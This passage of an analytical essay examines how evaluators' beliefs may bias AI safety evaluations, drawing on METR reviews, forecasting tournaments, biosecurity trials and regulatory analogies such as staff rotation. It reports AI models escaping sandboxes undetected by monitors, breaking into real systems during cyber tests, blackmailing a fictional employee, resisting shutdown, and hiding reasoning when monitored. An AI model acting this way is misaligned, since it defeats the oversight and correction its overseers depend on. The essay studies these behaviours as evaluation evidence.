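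Scoring can change a result just as much, though it looks more mechanical. In the weakly defended sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, 凤凰网科技 reports. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Out of 100 runs, the model therefore attempted 36 escapes, and about 16 succeeded undetected.

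Both 45% and 16% are correct. The 45% figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if someone bypassed the model's refusals or the model pursued a harmful goal of its own, while the 16% figure describes how the model behaved in the test as a whole. An evaluator who expects refusals to fail will prefer 45%, and one who regards refusal as a working safeguard will prefer 16%. To compare the 16% with earlier models' results, a reader would also need to know how often those models refused.

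People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One, who worked on mental health, said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held group discussions and several rounds of scoring to bring their judgments closer together. Another thought low agreement reflected real differences in what people consider safe.

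Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, which found that the developers of 94% of them disclosed uncertainty about how to label items. Developers often dropped borderline cases, which makes scores more consistent but removes the cases in which a scorer's beliefs would matter most. Five interviews are thin evidence, and the interviewees mostly worked on subjects such as bias and toxicity, where harm is harder to define than in a hacking test.

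### Interpreting the result and wording the conclusion

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much faster its models were improving than before. Their analysis of one index gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team that published only one of those analyses could have reported, without inventing a number, that the rate had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled.

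METR published the range, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", which readers can't weigh for themselves without seeing it.

The wording of a conclusion can change the impression it gives, even when everyone has the same number. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, using the private version of the same document, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but the company's version sounds more reassuring.

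UK AISI's wording leans the other way. It titled its summary of the monitoring study *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). The study also found that monitors caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions, and UK AISI concluded that monitoring was still useful. A title about what monitors still catch would also have been accurate, though it would have left out the trend.

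### Whether the model did it, and why

An evaluator's beliefs can influence a judgment about a model's motives far more than a count of what the model did. When the British and American institutes counted the steps Kimi K3 completed in a simulated cyberattack, evaluators could disagree about whether the simulation was realistic, but hardly about the count.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. The mistake explains much of a model's behaviour if the model was carrying out the exercise as instructed, but the behaviour is more worrying if the model kept attacking after seeing good evidence that the targets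 were real. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that the mistake was the better explanation, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that letter, according to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

Even the number of incidents depended on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. More searching can't settle the motive the way it could settle the count.

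Anthropic's general case about its models' motives rests on a series of judgments. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in its models. The report makes four supporting claims, based on such things as earlier models, the training methods and the company's tests, and rates this "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each. Their combined weight depends on how independent they are, which no scoring rule can settle. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each claim alone would divide the odds by three. If the claims are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. If all four fail together whenever a model can recognise a test, they are worth little more than one claim, and the chance is still about 8%.

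### Do beliefs change technical findings?

No known experiment has measured the effect of beliefs on AI evaluators, but researchers have run similar experiments in other fields. In a 2013 study, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' case files for risk. The researchers led some experts to think they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

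The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores. On a checklist for psychopathy, which asks for judgments about traits such as lack of remorse, the gap was up to 0.85 standard deviations. With that gap, about four in five of the prosecution's experts would score an offender higher than the average defence expert would. On a second instrument, which mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions, the largest gap was about half as big. Firmer scoring rules seem to have reduced the bias without removing it.

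The experiment changed whom the experts thought they were working for, not what they believed. It therefore supports the claim that companies can influence evaluators at least as much as it supports the claim that believers are biased.

The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau studied belief more directly, by analysing an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it. Other participants rated the teams' methods and gave lower marks to those with strong views on either side.

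The overall influence of belief was probably modest. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, published by Breznau and many colleagues in 2022, found that beliefs and expertise barely predicted the results, and more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained. The two analyses are compatible, because if beliefs had a correlation of 0.2 with the estimates, they would explain only 4% of the variation, but the teams at the two extremes would still differ on average. Beliefs were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the teams, such as training, might also have played a part.

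Staff at an AI institute have more freedom than these teams had, because the institute also chooses the question and collects the data. Several colleagues usually review its findings, but this helps only if they don't all share the same expectations.

### A warning from inside UK AISI

Summerfield and colleagues, the twelve UK AISI researchers who compared work on scheming AI with attempts to teach apes sign language, want experiments that could prove a worried researcher wrong. In some studies, researchers tell a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down. The model sometimes carries on answering, and the researchers report that it resisted being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a harmless version of the same conflict, by telling a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. If the model wavers just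 as often, the shutdown result may reflect contradictory instructions rather than a drive to survive.

They make a similar complaint about an Anthropic study in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

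Summerfield and colleagues also answer objections they expected from other safety researchers. One is that a single example is enough when the worst case is so bad. They respond that nobody can tell a habit from an accident without repeating the test, much as one wrong line call doesn't make a tennis player a cheat. The objection is stronger than they allow when the claim is about what a model can do, since one success proves the ability, but it is weak when the claim is about what a model tends to do.

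Summerfield and colleagues also expect the reply that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because a mistake could be catastrophic. They answer that the stakes should not affect how researchers assess the evidence. They partly concede a third point, that AI changes so fast that waiting for every control experiment could make a study useless.

The incidents of 2026 have since strengthened the worried side's case, because agents acted against real systems and not just in fictional blackmail scenarios. But many of these agents were taking cyber tests that asked them to attack something, so people still disagree about how much of their behaviour was simply following instructions.

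The ape paper thanks Geoffrey Irving and Joseph Bloom for comments. Irving has put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, and Bloom later co-wrote UK AISI's monitoring study. Strong worry among senior staff evidently didn't stop the institute from publishing an attack on alarming research.

The monitoring study follows some of the paper's advice. It compares new models with older ones, and it claims only that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, but interpreting that figure requires the rate in ordinary tasks. The 96% is weak evidence that the model can recognise a test if it does the same in 90% of ordinary tasks, and much stronger evidence if it does so in only 10%.

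### Worried reviewers who agreed that the risk was low

METR has its roots in the AI safety community, so its work is a useful test of the claim that believers exaggerate. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

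METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow the same pattern:

| Date | METR on the level of risk | METR on the argument or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | agreed that the risk of sabotage was low | the tests could have missed misaligned reasoning |
| March 2026 | agreed that it was very low but not negligible | several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | agreed that the risk from automated research was very low | the evidence in the report was inadequate |
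| November 2026 | agreed that the risk from automated research was low | the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The table draws on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its reviews of March and May 2026, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

METR's staff didn't use each weak argument as a reason to call the risk high, as reviewers who wanted to sound an alarm could have done. That counts against the simplest version of the charge of bias. METR may still have a subtler bias, demanding more from an argument that a model is safe than from one that it is dangerous. The industry toxicologists had the opposite bias. To find out, somebody would have to give METR's reviewers an equally flawed argument for high risk and see whether they criticised it as severely.

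The agreement could also come from a bias towards the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The criticisms in the published review make it hard to believe that METR was simply trying to please Anthropic, but a friendly reviewer might still give the company the benefit of the doubt on the final rating.

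### What evaluators could blind, register or repeat

Medical researchers limit bias by blinding, which means the people involved aren't told which treatment a patient received. They also register their plans in advance, so nobody can change the main measure after seeing the results. Summerfield and colleagues recommend advance registration for research on scheming. Both methods would work for some parts of an AI evaluation but not others.

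| Step | Blinding | Advance registration | Repetition by another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the danger | not possible | list the dangers considered and left out | another team can draw up its own list |
| Building the task | difficult | fix the tools, defences and instructions | possible if the first team shares the task |
| Drawing out ability | hide the developer's name from testers | fix the number of attempts and the time allowed | easy for downloadable models |
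| Scoring | hide the model's name and mix in harmless cases | define success and say how to count refusals | easy with saved transcripts |
| Interpreting | show readers the results without the model's name | name the main analysis and the alternatives | possible if the evidence is available |
| Wording | difficult | agree a phrase for each range of results | ask a second person to write the conclusion |

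Scoring is the easiest step to protect. An institute could remove the model names from a set of transcripts, add some from the harmless dessert version of a test, and give them to scorers who don't know which is which. UK AISI's monitoring study called one model only "Derwent" and did not publicly disclose its developer, but that doesn't blind the institute's own staff. Even with the names removed, some evaluators might recognise a familiar model by its style.

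An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, even in a blinded test, whereas patients in a good drug trial don't know which treatment they are getting. In UK AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. If a model behaves differently under test, even an unbiased scorer can produce a misleading result.

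Registering a test plan in advance would be most useful where a small decision, such as whether to count refusals, could change the headline result. An institute could file its plan with an outside body and keep it confidential until the results came out, so that developers couldn't prepare their models for the test. It couldn't register a test for behaviour nobody had imagined, but evaluators should still be free to follow up unexpected behaviour. They could report it separately and then test it again under a new plan.

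Evaluations of the most advanced closed models are the hardest to repeat, because another team would also need the company's cooperation. Joint testing by two institutes helps with this. Secrecy makes evaluations harder to check even when the model is available. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is keeping its framework for evaluating advanced AI unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an American evaluation followed it.

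An institute could also measure the effect of belief directly by asking its evaluators for their views on AI risk, having them all score the same unlabelled transcripts, and comparing the more worried half with the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the biggest one in Murrie's experiment, it would need about 22 people in each group. For a gap half that size, it would need about 90 in each group. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could run the smaller study by itself but would need to borrow evaluators for the larger one.

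## Have the believers' forecasts been wrong?

If an institute ran that comparison and found that its worried evaluators scored the same transcripts more harshly, it would know that belief affects judgment, but not which group was right. A belief that differs from the average is a bias only if it is less accurate. The obvious check is how well the people who hold it have predicted events.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts. Weather forecasters make one every day, so after a year or two anyone can count how often it rained on days they gave a 10% chance of rain. No one can check forecasts of human extinction this way.

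Suppose two people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and 0.38%. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to compare the two. Survival, to which they gave probabilities of 97% and 99.62%, would favour the lower estimate by only 1.03 to 1. Humanity would have to survive about 112 such centuries, each with an independent risk, for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

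Public warnings of imminent disaster are often imprecise, which makes them harder to test. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. It is hard to say what event would show that this time had run out.

### The tournament of 2022

One way around the problem is to ask the same people for some forecasts that can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the extinction estimates compared earlier come from this tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other sources of risk. They refined their forecasts in teams and could earn money for accuracy and for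 persuading others.

Hadshar's account, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
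| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants would be, as one might expect of people who mostly talk to each other.

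That pattern is awkward for believers, but it doesn't prove bias. Someone who thinks the danger will come from AI systems nobody has built yet should also make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

The format may also have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants recalled slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another, quoting the tournament's report, wrote that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The experts were therefore more like the believers critics worry about than a random sample of specialists would have been.

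Nobody could score the forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best were less worried. Among AI experts, the best fifth, only five people, gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. High scores on this measure are therefore doubtful evidence of accuracy about the future.

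### The record on what AI can do

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
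| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were closer on all four questions. The outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them, so multiplying the four ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour would overstate their advantage. The fair figure is probably closer to the ratio for a single question, which was between two and four.

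The experts were ahead on AI, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had answers, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with a forecaster's estimates of long-term risk. One reason may be that the most and least worried participants largely agreed about 45 shorter-range indicators, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted in the comments on the announcement. Where their predictions matched, the outcomes can't show which group was right about long-term risk.

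Events since then have made forecasts of slower progress look worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters had also expected the best AI model to reach an 80% success rate by the end of the year on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. A model did so in April.

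The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism and encourages people to work on AI risk. But he reports his own misses, and anyone can check the scores and revenues. His review also shows that people worried about AI were not the only ones to foresee fast progress. The leaders of AI companies did too, and were only slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. These leaders had an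 interest in making AI sound impressive, whatever they thought of its dangers.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers to a survey with results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. An institute that had relied on that forecast would have been underprepared for one of the abilities it exists to measure.

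### The record on harm

Warnings about what people would do with AI have a poorer record. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Defenders can argue that the caution gave others time to prepare, or that the warning was early rather than false, since people did use later models to produce spam in bulk. But evaluators often have to judge one particular model, and the alarm about GPT-2 turned out to be excessive.

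*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar split in the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known believers in AI risk. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast through 2026. He correctly expected chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and agents. He also expected AI propaganda to surge and AI systems to change people's political views. He has since said that the propaganda fell short of what he feared and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

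*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo published with others in 2025, shows the same pattern. Kokotajlo's group estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Todd, who cites that estimate, counts it among the most accurate forecasts. But in the scenario, China brings its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, whereas several of them still compete independently. Nardo, a member of the same community, concludes that its methods work much better for technology than for politics.

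Researchers have tested AI help with biological weapons more carefully than any other harm. RAND, which critics had attacked for its links to effective altruism and its grants from Open Philanthropy, ran one of the first experiments. If beliefs or funders decided results, RAND should have found a serious danger.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model from summer 2023. The teams spent up to seven weeks on written plans, which eight specialists rated from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (fully achievable). No team produced a satisfactory plan, and teams with AI averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of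 the time.

The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI access from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. One of the models also refused many questions. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to AI, and warned that later models might be more useful. The result is good evidence that RAND was willing to publish a reassuring finding, but much weaker evidence that AI posed no danger.

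OpenAI ran a similar experiment, with people working alone, and reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant (Walsh 2024). A later review, co-written by Hooker of the AI company Cohere, concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk and that much of the research claiming otherwise was speculative.

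Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), then reached the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They found that three models from 2024 could give accurate guidance on a difficult virology task. They argued that safety assessments were falsely reassuring because they put too much weight on hands-on skill. But they judged only the models' instructions and did not watch anyone try to follow them.

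In a trial in summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete harmless tasks like those involved in making a virus. By then OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the novices with AI (about four people) finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. The novices with AI tended to get slightly further through the individual steps.

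Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast that 27% of the novices with AI would finish. Superforecasters said 16% and virologists 40%, with biosecurity experts in between. The virologists, who knew the most about the subject, overestimated the danger most. The superforecasters came closest on AI's practical use, although they had been the least accurate in predicting its test scores. The groups were small enough for chance to explain these differences, and virologists aren't necessarily worried about AI catastrophe.

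They also responded to the evidence. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed noticeably. Seeing one experimental result and each other's forecasts reduced disagreement more than four months of argument had in the tournament.

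The trial's results apply only to novices using models from mid-2025. Anthropic has since found that AI gives a clearer benefit to trained biologists writing plans, though none of their plans was fully workable. No known laboratory trial has tested whether AI helps experienced people carry out such work, though they would probably be the first people AI made more dangerous.

### What each side should have expected

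A believer in AI risk usually expects AI to improve quickly, help people do harm, act in ways its makers did not intend and eventually threaten everyone. A complete sceptic doubts all four. The table shows what each view implied for 2025 and 2026.

| Subject | Believer | Sceptic | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in mathematics and programming | fast progress | slow progress | faster than almost anyone forecast | believer |
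| Propaganda and persuasion | a surge | little change | less than believers feared | sceptic |
| Help for novices in a laboratory | a clear benefit | little benefit | no clear benefit in mid-2025 | sceptic |
| AI agents acting outside their task | serious incidents | failures only in contrived tests | agents broke into real systems | believer, with disputes about why |
| Global catastrophe | probably not yet | no | none | neither |

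Few people fit either column exactly. The heads of AI companies expected fast progress and often played down the danger. Someone can also fear AI and still expect its development to take decades. Todd notes that most forecasters on both sides correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

The table suggests which of a believer's expectations an institute should trust. Staff who took rapid progress seriously had good reason to prepare harder tests, and an institute guided by superforecasters would have prepared too late. On misuse, the same staff should want evidence from people attempting the task before they treat a high test score as a sign of danger. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy similarly found that participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures,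 including, to a lesser extent, economic ones.

This doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is. Some sceptics in the tournament argued that AI would stall without new breakthroughs, and the past two years have badly weakened that argument. Others argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that people would defend themselves, or that nobody would give AI control of critical systems. Scores on mathematics tests have little bearing on those claims.

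The superforecasters' own answers suggest how much the speed of AI progress should affect their forecasts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while that of the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption allowed almost half a century, so a superforecaster who now expects such AI within a few years might go higher than 1%. But even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was half the 2% that the experts had given without it.

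## Rotation and external review as remedies

A forecasting record may show which expectations deserve more trust, but a minister can't use it to determine whether an evaluator has judged a particular model fairly. Other agencies protect such judgments by rotating staff or asking outsiders to review their work. Most of these arrangements are meant to stop officials from growing too close to an industry, and they may do much less about a belief that the officials share.

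### Moving officials before ties form

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in posts open to bribery. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999; journal version 2004) tested whether rotation reduces bribery by having students in Bonn play a 30-round game, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. One player, the firm, could send up to 9 talers (a play currency) to another, the official, who received three times that amount. The official then chose between two options. One gave each of them 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session.

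When the same pairs played throughout, firms sent an average of 2.93 talers a round and officials chose the harmful option 43.3% of the time. When the software reshuffled the pairs every round, the figures fell to 1.65 talers and 14.3%. Choosing the harmful option cost an official 6 talers, and after a reshuffle the official probably wouldn't be paired with the same firm, which could have repaid the favour.

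Abbink took the results for fixed pairs from an earlier experiment, so students weren't randomly assigned to the two versions. Later work supports the effect on officials. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials repaid bribes less often when they faced strangers.

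An AI company can reward a lenient evaluator without bribery, through a pleasant working relationship or the prospect of a job. Rotating evaluators between companies should make the working relationship less influential, because somebody else will test the company's next model. Rotation does less about the prospect of a job, since an evaluator could hope for one at any company in the rotation. It does nothing about the influence a company has through access to its models, which it grants to the institute as a whole.

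The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much longer experience of rotation. It has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978 and has repeatedly changed how long they may stay. The limit rose from three years to five in 1981, was removed in 1984 and returned to five in 1988, and by 1997 a move to seven was about to start (Callan, 1997, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*). In 2025 the commission raised it to ten because it couldn't fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Inspectors have to live near their plants, so the old limit forced them to move home at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*).

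The commission dropped the limit in 1984 after Congress's auditors warned that compulsory moves would drive out experienced inspectors. The auditors also noted that an inspector needs one to two years to get to know a plant. An inspector who needs 18 months would be fully proficient for half of a three-year posting and 85% of a ten-year one.

Nobody seems to have measured how the limit affects inspectors' judgment. Callan wrote that the five-year rule "appears to have contributed" to objectivity but gave no figures. The commission rates itself on inspectors' objectivity, and in an NRC summary it blamed a poor rating for 2025 on a government shutdown. If a shutdown can lower the rating, the rating presumably measures whether inspectors got varied experience rather than whether their findings were fair.

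The NRC also uses less disruptive methods. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. A manual that the NRC (2026) issued in June requires inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. An AI institute could copy these rules without losing anyone's expertise.

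### Why rotation leaves a shared belief alone

An older NRC manual limited inspectors to seven years at one plant but didn't limit the number of plants they could serve at, so the same people could move from plant to plant for their whole careers. Similarly, if evaluators at an AI institute all come from one community, rotation replaces one believer in AI risk with another.

Rotation can even make the institute's estimates worse. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous ability. All the evaluators share a belief that makes them overstate this chance by 8 percentage points, and those who have dealt with one company for years understate it by 5 points for that company's models. The company's regular evaluator therefore reports 13%, while a replacement with no ties reports 18%. Rotation has removed a real bias but moved the estimate further from the truth. If the evaluators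 had no shared bias, the same change would have corrected the estimate from 5% to 10%.

Institutes could also rotate people between tasks. A cyber specialist who joins a biology team may ask why it scores vague answers as dangerous, a practice the team no longer questions. But the newcomer can't replace a virologist. Red teams, which attack a model to find its flaws, could probably move more easily, because many of their techniques work on models from different companies. They would still lose some of what they had learned about one company's safeguards.

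Short contracts are a different kind of rotation and may backfire. Someone who must leave an institute after two years will soon need another job, most obviously at an AI company. Bringing in civil servants from other departments would do more to vary beliefs, though they would take longer to become useful.

### Auditors the company can't choose

Rotating auditors did not make pollution audits reliable in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and the going price was often too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements.

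Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, while other plants reported paying about 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

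Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal standard. The new rules cut these false readings by 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

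Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This supports the view that AI institutes should worry about incentives before they worry about whom they hire. But the auditors had a financial reason to report less pollution than they found, whereas a sincere believer in AI risk may not know that their judgment is biased.

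The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the payment had an effect of its own.

An AI institute could assign evaluators to models at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. An evaluator who ran ten tests in a year would then have an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. Repeat tests could expose both exaggeration and leniency if the second team could measure the same thing, such as how many steps of a simulated attack a model completed. They wouldn't work for forecasts or judgments about a model's motives, because the second team would have only its own opinion. If the second team shared the first team's beliefs, paying evaluators to agree with it would reward conformity.

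### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside specialists for nonbinding votes on some drugs before it decides. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action eventually matched 88% of the votes they could compare.

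An earlier study had suggested that the agency was more cautious than its advisers. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA disagreed with its advisory panels in 22% of cases between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the panels in three-quarters of those disagreements.

The figures for new drugs from Daval and colleagues suggest that most of the FDA's departures from panel votes were stricter than the panels' advice mainly because panels usually vote yes. A year after the votes, the agency had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs that panels favoured and had approved 8 of the 66 they opposed, so 73% of the departures were stricter decisions. But the FDA went against favourable and unfavourable votes at nearly the same rate, 15% and 12% respectively.

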